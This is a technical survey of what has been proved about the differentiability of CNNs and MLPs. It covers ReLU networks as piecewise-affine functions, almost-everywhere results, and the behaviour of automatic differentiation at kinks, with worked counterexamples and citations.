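| Gradual change of the Jacobian with the weights (Wu and Li) | no pre-activation exactly zero | no pre-activation changes sign between the weights compared |
| Convergence of small-step attacks (Weigand and colleagues) | C1 loss with a Lipschitz gradient | no weaker condition established for this proof |

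## What has been proved about the smoothness of CNNs and MLPs

If every activation function and pooling layer in a network is continuously differentiable (C1), so is the whole network. If the network contains ReLU or max-pooling, we can only guarantee in general that it is differentiable at almost every input. Both results have short proofs, but people often assume the second is stronger than it is.

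### The composition theorem

Let $f = f_L \circ \cdots \circ f_1$, where every layer $f_\ell$ is C1. Then $f$ is C1.

The proof is by induction on the number of layers. For one layer there is nothing to prove. Suppose that the first $\ell$ layers together compute a C1 function $g$. The next layer is differentiable too, so the chain rule applies:

$$J_{f_{\ell+1}\circ g}(x) = J_{f_{\ell+1}}(g(x))\; J_g(x).$$

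The first factor is continuous in $x$ because $g$ and $J_{f_{\ell+1}}$ are continuous, and the second is continuous by assumption. Each entry of the product is a sum of products of continuous functions and is therefore continuous, so the first $\ell+1$ layers compute a C1 function.

A layer $\sigma(Wx+b)$ is continuously differentiable (C1) whenever $\sigma$ is, because its Jacobian is $W$ with each row multiplied by the derivative of $\sigma$ at that unit's input, and this derivative varies continuously with $x$.

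Jentzen and colleagues use the same induction to prove that a fully connected network with differentiable activations is jointly differentiable in its weights and input. The induction works because $Wx+b$ is a polynomial in the entries of $W$, $b$ and $x$. Their lemma concludes only that the network is differentiable, but if the activations are C1, the derivative is also continuous by the argument above. The same argument applies to CNNs, because a convolution's matrix depends linearly on the kernel weights, and a linear map is C1.

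The theorem therefore covers MLPs and CNNs of any depth, with any weights, whose activations are sigmoid, tanh, softplus, GELU, SiLU, CELU or ELU with α = 1. These networks can also include average pooling, softmax, batch normalisation at inference and layer normalisation with ε > 0. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are allowed too, because a sum of C1 functions is C1. The theorem does not cover a network with even one ReLU or max-pooling layer, though such a network may still be C1, like the two ReLU units that compute a straight line. The general claim that the layers of CNNs and MLPs are continuously differentiable is true of a sigmoid network but false of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50.

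Some rectifiers are continuously differentiable. *Differentiable Neural Networks with RePU Activation* (Shen, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) studies the powers $\max(0,x)^p$ with $p \ge 2$, which have continuous derivatives up to order $p-1$. It uses these activations for statistical problems in which the training objective contains the network's derivatives. But a continuous derivative can still be large. For example, three layers that each square a positive input compute $x^8$, which has slope 1,024 at $x = 2$.

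### ReLU networks are continuous and piecewise affine

A ReLU network is continuous and Lipschitz in its input because it is a composition of functions with those properties. We can also describe its shape exactly using patterns, each of which assigns every one of the network's $N$ hidden units the value 1 (on) or 0 (off). If we fix a pattern and replace each ReLU with multiplication by its unit's value, the network becomes a chain of affine maps, so every pre-activation is an affine function of the input.

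The real network agrees with this affine one wherever the "on" units have positive pre-activations and the "off" units have negative or zero ones. These conditions are linear inequalities, so the inputs that satisfy them form a convex region with flat sides. There are at most $2^N$ patterns, so the network consists of at most $2^N$ affine pieces. Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *POLICE*, write such a network as

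$$f(x) = \sum_{\omega} (A_\omega x + b_\omega)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \in \omega\},$$

where each ω is a region and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x\in\omega\}$ is 1 inside it and 0 outside. The formula is exact for leaky ReLU, absolute value and max-pooling too.

The first layer's kinks lie on whole hyperplanes, but later layers can have kinks along bent surfaces. For example, the unit $\max(0,\ \max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)-1)$ changes from zero to positive along a boundary with three straight parts: $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ where both inputs are positive, $x_1 = 1$ where $x_2$ is negative, and $x_2 = 1$ where $x_1$ is negative.

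Within a region where the network is affine, the gradient exactly predicts the effect of any step that stays in the region. Balestriero and LeCun use this property in a method that adjusts a network's biases during training to make it affine throughout a chosen convex region. They show that the network is affine there if each unit's pre-activation has the same sign at every corner of the region. They also call this condition necessary, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, which is affine on the interval from −1 to 1, even though each unit's pre-activation has opposite signs at the two ends. The method made training steps 1.4 to 6.6 times slower in their tests, and it adds no computation after training. It would be hard to use against pixel-by-pixel attacks, because a box of perturbations to an image with 3,072 inputs has $2^{3072}$ corners.

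### Differentiable almost everywhere, proved twice

The direct proof uses the patterns again. Each unit has an affine pre-activation function for each pattern, which gives at most $N2^N$ functions in total. Apart from those that are zero at every input, each function is zero either on a hyperplane or nowhere. There are finitely many of these hyperplanes, so their union has zero volume.

If an input $x$ lies on none of these hyperplanes, the functions still on the list are all non-zero at $x$, so they all keep their signs in some small ball around $x$. It follows, layer by layer, that no unit switches inside the ball. The network is therefore affine there and differentiable at $x$.

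The second proof cites Rademacher's theorem, which states that every locally Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere. A function is locally Lipschitz if every point has a neighbourhood in which it is Lipschitz. *Towards a regularity theory for ReLU networks*, by Berner, Elbrächter and colleagues (2019), applies the theorem to ReLU networks as functions of their input. A lemma in *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) applies it to MLPs as functions of their weights, for any Lipschitz activations. An MLP may be only locally Lipschitz in its weights. For example, when $w_1$ is positive, the slope of $w_2\max(0,w_1)$ with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2$, which has no upper limit.

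Rademacher's theorem covers more activations, but the direct proof gives a stronger result: around almost every input there is a ball in which the derivative exists and is constant. A Lipschitz function need not have this property. Let $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ be a list of all the rational numbers between 0 and 1. The function $\sum_n 2^{-n}|x - q_n|$ is Lipschitz, so it is differentiable almost everywhere, but it has a kink at every $q_n$ and therefore in every interval between 0 and 1. A ReLU network cannot behave like this because it has only finitely many pieces.

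A derivative almost everywhere is enough to calculate a network's Lipschitz constant. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) estimates this constant for untrained networks with random weights, zero biases and sufficiently wide layers. With $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers, the constant is, up to a fixed factor, $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$ for perturbations measured by Euclidean length and $d\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ for those measured by the largest change to any input. The gradient at a single fixed input gives the same estimates without the factor $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, which is about 1.8 for ten hidden layers. One gradient is therefore a fair guide to the steepest slope anywhere in these networks, but the result does not extend to trained networks.

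### Pre-activations that are zero on a whole region

For some weights, a ReLU unit's pre-activation is exactly zero, the point where ReLU is not differentiable, over a whole region of inputs. In the network $\max(0,\, 5\max(0,x))$, this happens to the outer unit at every negative $x$. The network is still differentiable there because its output is constantly zero.

Where a ReLU's input is zero and has slope 0, the chain rule can't directly show that the output is differentiable, because it multiplies that slope by ReLU's slope at zero, which doesn't exist. In general, the chain rule can fail for functions that are differentiable only almost everywhere. Berner and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the usual chain-rule formula is still correct at almost every input. Let $v$ be a unit's pre-activation, as a function of the input. Where $v$ is positive, the unit's output equals $v$ and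 so has the same slope. Where $v$ is zero or negative, the output is zero, and its slope is also zero at almost every point, by a known theorem that a locally Lipschitz function has derivative zero at almost every point of a set on which it is constant. The same theorem applies to $v$ on the set where $v = 0$. If that set has positive volume, the slope of $v$ is zero at almost every point in it, so whatever number we choose as ReLU's slope at zero gets multiplied by zero.

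Networks with a pre-activation of zero on a whole region are not in the general position that Jordan and Dimakis require, so they have zero volume in weight space. Such exceptions can still be common in practice. Programmers often start training with all biases equal to zero, and networks with zero biases also have zero volume. The first-layer kinks of such a network all pass through the origin, so a network with two inputs and three first-layer units (none of them with all weights zero), for example, is not in general position.

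### Smoothness in the weights

The theory of training requires a derivative with respect to the weights, with the data held fixed. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU-type activations, almost every setting of the weights lies inside an open region where the training loss is differentiable. Multiplying a unit's weight vector by a positive number keeps the weights in the same region, because it never changes the sign of a pre-activation.

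Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, extend this to a much larger class. A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near each point, which is a stronger condition than being C∞. They call an activation piecewise analytic if it is analytic between consecutive breakpoints. They prove that, for any fixed input, a fully connected, convolutional or softmax attention network with such activations is analytic at almost every setting of its weights.

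The result does not follow just from composing layers, because a composition of functions that are analytic almost everywhere may not be analytic almost everywhere. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar give an example with a function $h$ that has no derivative anywhere. Define $f(x,y)$ as $h(x)$ when $y = 0$ and as 0 otherwise. This function is analytic except on the line $y = 0$. But if the previous layer is $g(x) = (x, 0)$, all of its outputs are on that line, and the composition $f(g(x))$ is $h(x)$.

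Neural networks avoid this problem because each layer has its own weights. If the previous layer's output $z$ is not zero, the weights $w$ for which $w\cdot z$ equals a given breakpoint form a hyperplane, which has zero volume. If $z$ stays at zero when the earlier weights change slightly, the pre-activation is constant, so the activation is constant too and therefore differentiable. The proof shows by induction that the boundary between these two cases also has zero volume. The question is still open for recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step. We can treat a recurrent network as a deeper network in which several layers must have equal weights, but such weight settings have zero volume in the deeper network's weight space, so all of them could be exceptions.

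Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar use the theorem to show that, for almost every step size, a step of gradient descent cannot map a set of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume. So if the initial weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, training in exact arithmetic has probability zero of reaching weights where the loss is not analytic.

But being analytic almost everywhere does not limit how the output changes. The definition of a piecewise analytic activation does not require continuity, so the theorem also covers a network of sign units. The output of such a network changes only in jumps, and its derivative is zero wherever it exists.

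Other results about training require continuity but not differentiability. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (Majumdar, Deo and colleagues, August 2026) proves a consistency theorem for classifiers trained to resist corrupted labels and contaminated data. As the dataset grows, the best-fitting weights approach the set of weights that represent the true class probabilities, even though many different weights represent them. The theorem assumes independent examples from one distribution, a closed and bounded set of weights, a loss with an integrable bound, and an output that is continuous in the weights. MLPs, CNNs and transformers satisfy the last two conditions if their activations are continuous and grow at most linearly, and if the inputs have a finite average size. ReLU meets these activation requirements. Squared ReLU grows too fast to meet them, although it is C1 and ReLU is not.

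### Smoothness on average over the data

Classical statistics often needs more than continuity. It guarantees that the maximum likelihood estimate has the best possible accuracy in large samples if the model is "differentiable in quadratic mean", among other conditions. Let $p_\theta(x,y)$ be the probability density that a model with weights θ gives to input $x$ with label $y$. The model is differentiable in quadratic mean at θ if there is a vector of functions $\dot\ell_\theta(x,y)$ such that, as $h$ shrinks to zero,

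$$\int \Big(\sqrt{p_{\theta+h}} - \sqrt{p_\theta} - \tfrac12\, h^{\top}\dot\ell_\theta\,\sqrt{p_\theta}\Big)^2 d\mu \;=\; o(\|h\|^2).$$

The expression in brackets is the error of a first-order approximation. The integral adds up the square of this error over all inputs and labels, and the right-hand side means that the total shrinks faster than $\|h\|^2$. The derivative may fail to exist at some inputs, as long as they contribute little to the total.

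The one-weight network $\max(0, x-\theta)$ shows why it matters whether the inputs have a density. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and θ rises by a small $h$, the first-order prediction is wrong only for inputs between θ and θ + $h$, and by at most $h$. The mean squared error is $h^3/3$, which shrinks faster than $h^2$. If instead a fraction $q$ of the inputs equal θ exactly, the output at those inputs stays at zero when θ rises by $h$ but increases by $h$ when θ falls by $h$. Whatever slope we choose, the mean squared error in one of the two directions is at least $qh^2/4$. This does not shrink faster than $h^2$, so the condition fails.

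*Deep networks with ReLU activation functions can be smooth statistical models* (Rynkiewicz, 2022) proves a theorem of this kind for deep ReLU classifiers with bounded weights. Some components of the input may be discrete, as long as others have a density. In the paper's counterexample, the input has no density and can only be −1 or 1. The network is $\alpha\max(\beta x+\gamma, 0)$, and its derivative with respect to β and γ jumps where β = γ or β = −γ. The output is still continuous, and with α = 1, changing β by 0.01 changes it by at most 0.01. Rynkiewicz therefore goes too far in concluding that a slight change in the inputs or parameters may change the output significantly in such cases.

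As worded, the theorem also needs an exception for some weights. Take a unit $\max(0,\, w\cdot x + b)$ with $w = 0$ and $b = 0$, whose output a later layer uses. Its pre-activation is zero at every input. The unit's output is therefore constant in $x$, so the unit does not stop the network from meeting the theorem's condition on the inputs. But raising $b$ by $h$ raises the unit's output by $h$ at every input, while lowering $b$ has no effect, so averaging over inputs does not remove the kink at $b = 0$, whatever their density.

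Rynkiewicz illustrates the theory with an attack from an online tutorial by Zico Kolter and Aleksander Madry. A classifier gives a photograph of a hog a 0.996 probability of being a hog. A small perturbation lowers this to less than 0.00001 and raises the probability of "wombat" to more than 0.999. When Rynkiewicz adds Gaussian noise to the perturbed photograph, the probability of "hog" returns to more than 0.99. According to the paper, the model is not smooth without noise because pixels take only 256 values per colour channel, and adding noise makes the model smooth by giving the pixel values a density.

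This explanation is not convincing. Differentiability in quadratic mean concerns small changes to the weights, averaged over the data, whereas an attack makes one carefully chosen change to the input. Smoothness also does not prevent attacks, since the sigmoid network tested by Szegedy and colleagues was smooth and still vulnerable. A simpler explanation is that the perturbation was tuned to one exact image, so noise made it ineffective. The experiment used a single photograph and an attack computed without noise, so it leaves open whether an attacker who expected the noise would have succeeded.

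### From "almost everywhere" to "never in practice"

If the inputs have a density, an input lands in any given set of zero volume with probability zero. Without a density, that probability can be positive, and the condition is easy to overlook. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023), for instance, notes that practical activations are infinitely differentiable except at one point, such as zero for ReLU, and then approximates the network as linear for small changes in the input. But the inputs that bring a unit's pre-activation to that point form a whole surface, and each unit has its own surface. Whether real inputs land on these surfaces depends on the data, and an input that misses them may still be close to one.

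Images with flat areas do land on them. Take three neighbouring pixels, a kernel $(u, v)$ with $u > 0$, and max-pooling over the two sums:

$$\max(ux_1 + vx_2,\; ux_2 + vx_3).$$

If the three pixels are equal, the two sums tie, whatever the weights. Raising $x_1$ by $h$ then raises the output by $uh$, but lowering it has no effect, so there is no derivative with respect to $x_1$. The black background of a scanned digit or a patch of overexposed sky can produce many such ties. (A ReLU before the pooling removes the kink if both sums are negative, since the output is then zero and remains so under small changes.)

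The theorems about weights don't guarantee smoothness in the input. At three equal pixels, the two sums are the same function of $u$ and $v$, so the output is smooth in the weights even though it has a kink in the input.

Attacks can also move an input onto a kink. Suppose the inputs to the small network above, $3\max(0, x_1-x_2) + 2\max(0, 2x_1+x_2)$, are pixel values between 0 and 1. At (0.95, 0.97) the gradient is (4, 2), so an attacker who wants to raise the output by changing each pixel by 0.1 increases both and reaches (1.05, 1.07). Clipping to the allowed range then gives (1, 1), where the first unit's pre-activation is exactly zero. The same happens from every starting point with $0.9 \le x_1 < x_2 \le 1$. These points form a triangle of positive area, so choosing the starting point at random doesn't prevent it. Without clipping, the step would move every point in the triangle by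 the same amount, and only a set of zero area could land on any kink.

An exact search for the worst perturbation is even more likely to end at a kink. Suppose an attacker minimises one class's lead over another in a ReLU network, within a box around the image. The lead is affine on each linear region, and an affine function on a bounded region with flat sides reaches its minimum at a corner. That corner is either a corner of the box or a point where at least one unit's pre-activation is zero. For $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, which equals $|x|$, the minimum on the interval from −1 to 2 is at $x = 0$, the only point in the interval where the network has no derivative.

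## The chain rule and automatic differentiation at points without a derivative

Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow compute gradients by automatic differentiation. Each basic operation has a rule for its derivative, and the library combines these derivatives by the chain rule. Where an operation has no derivative, its rule usually returns a number anyway. For ReLU at zero, both libraries return 0. Attacks and sensitivity analyses use the resulting gradient, which can be wrong at such points even when the network as a whole has a derivative there.

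### Programs that get simple functions wrong

Després (2025), in *Differentiability Properties of Non-smooth Functions Used in Neural Networks*, gives an example that goes back to a 2003 paper by Murat and Trombetti. One layer copies a number $x$ into the pair $(x, x)$, and the next takes the maximum of the pair. The output is $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The chain rule should give this slope as

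$$\nabla\max(x,x)\cdot(1,1).$$

The gradient of $\max(y_1,y_2)$ is (1, 0) where $y_1 > y_2$ and (0, 1) where $y_1 < y_2$, and does not exist where they are equal. These ties form a line, which has zero area, so the maximum is differentiable almost everywhere. But the copying layer sends every $x$ to that line, so the chain rule's formula is undefined for every $x$.

Software avoids the problem by choosing a gradient for ties. The choices (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) all give the correct slope because the entries of each add up to 1. The choice (1, 1) would give a slope of 2 at every input, even though it changes the rule only on a set of zero area. The choice matters less for a single ReLU. Berner and colleagues proved that if its pre-activation is zero on a whole region, the chain rule multiplies the software's chosen slope by zero at almost every input there.

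Standard software also reports a slope of 0 at zero for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the other program for $x$. If the software uses $s$ as the slope of ReLU at zero, the chain rule gives

$$s - s\cdot(-1) = 2s.$$

Choosing $s = 1/2$ would give the correct derivative for this program but not for others. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ is always zero, but the software computes a slope of $-s^2$ at $x = 0$, which is correct only for $s = 0$.

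The error can be as large as we like. The program $\mathrm{zero}(x) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ returns 0 for every $x$, but its software derivative at $x = 0$ is 1. In *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020), Bolte and Pauwels add multiples of such a program to other functions. If we compute $x^2$ as $x^2 + 1000\,\mathrm{zero}(x-3)$, the software returns a slope of 1,006 at $x = 3$, where the true slope is 6. The result of automatic differentiation therefore depends on how a program computes a function as well as on the function itself.

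Després reports a case in PyTorch, found by Boustany, that involves no artificial zero. Two programs compute the maximum of four numbers. One goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far, and the other calls PyTorch's built-in maximum. For the input $t\cdot(1,2,3,4)$, the difference between their outputs is zero for every $t$. At $t = 0$ all four numbers tie. The loop assigns the whole gradient to the first number, which gives a slope of 1, while the built-in function divides it equally among the four, which gives 2.5. PyTorch therefore computes a slope of −1.5 for the difference. Either slope is defensible for the maximum itself, which has slope 1 to the left of zero and 4 to the right.

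### Three arguments from "measure zero"

*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives counterexamples to three versions of a common defence of automatic differentiation, which holds that kinks cannot matter because they have zero volume, or "measure zero". In each counterexample, the inner function $f$ and the outer function $g$ are continuous and differentiable almost everywhere.

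Even if $f$ and $g$ are each differentiable almost everywhere, the composition $g(f(x))$ may not be. Lee, Yu and colleagues give a counterexample based on the Cantor set, which is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after we remove its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. The gaps have a total length of 1, so the set has zero length. If we make every gap half as wide, we get a "fat" Cantor set of length 1/2. The function $f$ stretches each of the narrower gaps to twice its width, which maps the fat set onto the thin one. The function $g$ is zero on the thin set and has a bump of height $2^{-k}$ over each gap of width $3^{-k}$. Near every point of the fat set, the composition has bumps that are taller than their distance from the point. The difference quotient is therefore above 1 in absolute value at some points arbitrarily close by and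 0 at others, so the composition has no derivative on a set of length 1/2.

The chain rule can fail even if the composition is also differentiable almost everywhere. Let $f(x) = 1/2$ and $g(y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1/2) + 1/2$. The composition $g(f(x))$ is constant, but the chain rule uses the derivative of $g$ at 1/2, where $g$ has a kink, so the formula is undefined for every $x$.

Any number filled in for the missing slope fixes this example, because the slope of $f$ is zero. But for some compositions, no number works. Suppose $f$ is still the stretching function and $g$ is the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 but is flat on every gap of the thin set. The stretching function rises only on the narrow gaps of the fat set, so its slope is 0 at almost every point of the fat set itself. The composition is flat on those gaps and rises only on the fat set, where its slope is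 2 at almost every point. The chain rule cannot give this slope, whatever number is filled in for the missing slope of $g$, because it multiplies that number by 0.

### Differentiating the formula in use

Practical networks do not contain Cantor functions. Lee, Yu and colleagues define a class of functions that excludes their counterexamples but includes practically every operation that automatic differentiation libraries support. They call a function piecewise analytic under analytic partition, or PAP, if its inputs can be divided into a finite or countable number of pieces, with an analytic formula for the function on each. Each formula must be defined on an open set containing its piece. Each piece must be the set of inputs that satisfy a finite list of conditions of the form $a(x) > 0$ or $a(x) \le 0$, where every $a$ is analytic.

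The same function can have several descriptions of this kind. ReLU is $x$ for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, but it is also $x$ for positive inputs, 0 for negative inputs and $5x$ at zero, since $5x$ is 0 there. We get an *intensional derivative* by choosing a description and differentiating the formula on each piece. These two descriptions give ReLU slopes of 0 and 5 at zero, and replacing the 5 with any other number gives that number as the slope.

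The maximum of two numbers allows less freedom. A formula that covers the whole line of ties must equal $y_1$ on that line, so its slope in the direction (1, 1) is 1, and the entries of its gradient add up to 1. This sum gives the correct derivative for the program that copies $x$. A description can treat individual ties separately, but only countably many, and together they have zero length.

The proof that automatic differentiation works for PAP functions has three steps:

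1. If we compose two PAP functions, we can compose their formulas piece by piece. The formulas are analytic, so the ordinary chain rule applies to them.
2. Multiplying intensional derivatives therefore gives an intensional derivative of the composition at every input, kinks included.
3. An intensional derivative can differ from the ordinary derivative only where one of countably many non-constant analytic functions is zero, and these places have zero volume.

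So if the software uses an intensional derivative for every basic operation, the result it computes for the whole program is also an intensional derivative, which equals the true derivative at almost every input. The theorem also covers programs with if-statements.

This explains the result for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. At $x = 0$, the software uses the formula 0 for each ReLU, so its formula for the whole program is 0 − 0. It differentiates that formula correctly, but the formula matches the program only at $x = 0$.

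Some derivative rules used in software do not meet the theorem's condition. PyTorch and TensorFlow return infinity as the slope of the square root at zero, which is not an intensional derivative. The function $\sqrt{0\cdot x}$ is constantly zero, but the software multiplies 0 by infinity and returns "not a number" as its derivative for every $x$. Surrogate gradients, which replace the zero slope of a step function with a slope more useful for training, also fail the condition.

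An algorithm can also fail even when the derivative it uses is correct almost everywhere. Lee, Yu and colleagues describe a program that computes $x^2$ but has a separate branch for $x = 1$, which returns the constant 1. Automatic differentiation gives a slope of 0 at that point, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. A gradient attack starting from such a point would also get stuck.

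### Conservative gradients

Bolte and Pauwels (2019) reach a similar result in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* by starting from integration. The change in a smooth function along a path is the integral of its slope, and they accept as generalised gradients any vectors for which this remains true.

Let $f$ be locally Lipschitz, and let $D(x)$ be a non-empty, closed and bounded set of vectors for each input $x$. Bolte and Pauwels call $D$ a conservative field for $f$ if, for every path $\gamma$ from $x$ to $y$,

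$$f(y) - f(x) = \int_0^1 v(t)\cdot\dot\gamma(t)\,dt,$$

whichever vector $v(t)$ we choose from $D(\gamma(t))$ at each moment. (The path must be absolutely continuous, the choice must be measurable, and $D$ must contain the limits of its own vectors at nearby points.) The vectors in $D(x)$ are conservative gradients.

For ReLU, $D(0)$ can be any closed and bounded set that contains 0 and 1. While a path stays at zero, its velocity is zero, so the choice of slope doesn't affect the integral. For the maximum of two numbers, a path can travel along the line where the two numbers are equal with velocity (1, 1), so the entries of $v$ must add to 1 almost everywhere on that line. The analysis of PAP functions gave the same condition.

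Bolte and Pauwels prove that $D(x)$ contains only the ordinary gradient at almost every $x$, and that automatic differentiation produces conservative gradients. At every point, the weighted averages of the vectors in $D(x)$ include the whole Clarke subdifferential and can include much more. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ at zero, combining the interval from 0 to 1 for each ReLU gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the true slope, 1, and the value the software returns, 0.

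The path formula also repairs the step in Hein and Andriushchenko's proof that fails when an attack moves along a kink. For the small network

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 3\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) + 2\max(0,\,2x_1+x_2)$$

and any input with $x_1 = x_2 > 0$, software that uses slope $s$ for ReLU at zero returns $(4+3s,\; 2-3s)$. In the direction (1, 1) this gives a rate of change of 6 for every $s$, which is correct because $f(t,t) = 6t$. For any ReLU network, integrating the software's gradient along a path gives the exact change in the output, even if the whole path lies on a kink.

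The theories of PAP functions and conservative fields both replace the derivative with something that may not be unique but still obeys a chain rule and agrees with the ordinary derivative almost everywhere. Both show that automatic differentiation software computes this replacement, but neither limits the error at the remaining points. Conservative fields require a locally Lipschitz function, and Bolte and Pauwels use them to prove that training by stochastic gradient descent converges for non-smooth networks. The PAP theory's replacements, called intensional derivatives, need less advanced mathematics, extend to higher derivatives and allow discontinuous functions.

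Després uses "associated gradients", which are very close to intensional derivatives, to state the chain rule for derivatives with respect to the network's input. This version allows any Lipschitz inner function, provided the outer function is Lipschitz and made of continuously differentiable pieces. The counterexample of Lee, Yu and colleagues does not apply because it uses the Cantor function, which is not Lipschitz.

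### Networks with machine numbers

A 32-bit number can take only about $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, different values. A finite set of numbers has zero length, so the theorems above can hold even if the software's derivative is wrong at every number it can represent. This happens if we start with a program for $x$ and add $\mathrm{zero}(x-c)$ for every machine number $c$. The software then computes a slope of 2 at all of them, although the true slope is 1.

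In *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) construct a similar program, but prove that automatic differentiation is much more reliable for ordinary networks. They fix the input and differentiate with respect to the weights and biases. If every unit has its own bias, the software returns the true derivative wherever one exists.

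When a ReLU's pre-activation is exactly zero, raising its bias slightly raises its output at rate 1, while lowering the bias leaves the output at zero. If the later layers passed this change on with a non-zero slope, the network would have a kink. So if the network has a derivative there, the later layers must multiply the change by zero, which also cancels whatever slope the software uses for the ReLU.

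The same idea gives a way to check, with little computation, whether the network has a derivative at a given input. It lacks one exactly when some unit is at a kink and the software's derivative of the network's output with respect to that unit's output is not zero. For programs in general, deciding whether a derivative exists is NP-hard.

Lee, Park and Aiken also count the settings of the weights and biases at which the network has no derivative. Fix everything except one unit's bias. At most one value of that bias makes the pre-activation exactly zero, so the unit is at its kink in at most a fraction $1/|\mathbb{M}|$ of all settings, where $|\mathbb{M}|$ is the number of machine numbers. Adding this up over all the units gives

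$$\text{share of settings without a derivative} \;\le\; \frac{\text{number of ReLUs}}{|\mathbb{M}|}.$$

A network with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each has 1,024 ReLUs in total. With 32-bit weights the bound is $2^{10}/2^{32}$, or about one setting in 4.2 million. With 16-bit weights it is $2^{10}/2^{16}$, or one in 64. If the loss we differentiate depends on many examples, we multiply the bound by the number of examples. The bound can't be improved by much in general, because some networks reach half of it.

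Without biases, the software can be wrong where a derivative exists, as with $\mathrm{ReLU}(w) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-w)$ at $w = 0$. For ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, the bound stays the same, but it now covers the settings where no derivative exists and those where the software gets the derivative wrong, combined. Many CNNs fall outside both results. Their convolutions usually share one bias among many units, which doesn't count as a separate bias for each, and the theorems also exclude max-pooling and skip connections around a ReLU.

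### What software returns where no derivative exists

At a kink of the whole network, we can still try to compute a member of the Clarke subdifferential. No member is larger than the local Lipschitz constant, so a member can underestimate the network's steepness but cannot overestimate it. Software can also return a value outside the subdifferential. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has slope 1/2 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero is the interval from 1/2 to 1, but standard software returns 0.

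Park, Chun and Lee (2024), in *What Does Automatic Differentiation Compute for Neural Networks?*, work out when this happens for derivatives with respect to the weights. It depends on the biases, max-pooling and the batch size, which is the number of examples whose losses the software combines before differentiating. In every row of the table, the slope the software uses at each activation's kink belongs to that activation's Clarke subdifferential.

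| Biases | Batch size | Max-pooling | Further condition on slopes at kinks | Always in the Clarke subdifferential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one for each unit | 1 | no | none | yes |
| one for each unit | 2 or more | no | none | no |
| one for each unit | any | no | same mix of left and right slopes throughout a layer | yes |
| shared, as in CNNs | any | no | same mix of left and right slopes throughout a layer | yes |
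| none | any | no | none | no |
| shared, as in CNNs | any | yes | same mix of left and right slopes throughout a layer | no |

ReLU has only one kink, so any fixed slope from 0 to 1 is the same mix of the left and right slopes throughout a layer. PyTorch's choice of 0 therefore works for CNNs without max-pooling, such as ConvNeXt and MobileNetV3. But ReLU6, which caps ReLU at 6, and HardTanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, each have two kinks. PyTorch returns a slope of 0 at both. For ReLU6, this is the left slope at 0 but the right slope at 6, so the condition fails.

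HardSigmoid, which rises in a straight line from 0 at −3 to 1 at 3, shows how a batch of two can then go wrong. Let the examples be 3 and −3, and let $w$ be a bias. Near $w = 0$,

$$\mathrm{HardSigmoid}(3+w) + \mathrm{HardSigmoid}(-3+w) = 1 + \frac{w}{6}.$$

The kinks of the two examples cancel each other, leaving a slope of 1/6. PyTorch cannot detect the cancellation because it differentiates each term separately, so it adds 0 and 0 and returns 0.

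Max-pooling can produce the opposite error. The function $\max(u+b,\,b) - \max(-u+b,\,b)$ equals $u$, but if the software picks the first entry in a tie, it returns a slope of 2 at $u = 0$ instead of the correct 1.

Park and colleagues looked for such failures in real training and found none. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST in batches of 128. Over the 9,380 steps of a run, activations landed exactly on a kink an average of 9.8 times with HardTanh, 13.8 times with HardSigmoid and never with ReLU6. Each time, the previous layer's outputs for the examples in the batch were linearly independent. This guarantees that automatic differentiation returns a member of the Clarke subdifferential, because small changes to the weights can then move each example's activation to either side of its kink, independently of the others.

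They also trained three CNNs with max-pooling on CIFAR-10. Ties occurred in 3.2 to 4.2 percent of the first pooling layer's windows, often because neighbouring patches of the image were identical. Ties of this kind do not affect derivatives with respect to the weights. Ties between entries with different derivatives occurred at 1,436 of the 7,820 training steps for VGG11, and at 3,905 for ResNet18. They solved a linear program for each layer and confirmed that the software's output was in the Clarke subdifferential at every step.

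### Changing the slope at zero

If kinks are as rare as the theorems suggest, the slope that software uses for ReLU at zero should not affect training. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) state a theorem that, in exact arithmetic with random initial weights and a random step size, training follows the same path for any choice of this slope, with probability 1.

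To test this, they trained two copies of a fully connected network on MNIST with 32-bit numbers, using the same initial weights and batches but setting ReLU's slope at zero to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. The weights stayed exactly equal until step 65, when a pre-activation in the first hidden layer was exactly zero and the weights suddenly separated. Repeating the slope 0 run reproduced its weights exactly, which rules out other sources of randomness. With 64-bit numbers, the two copies never separated.

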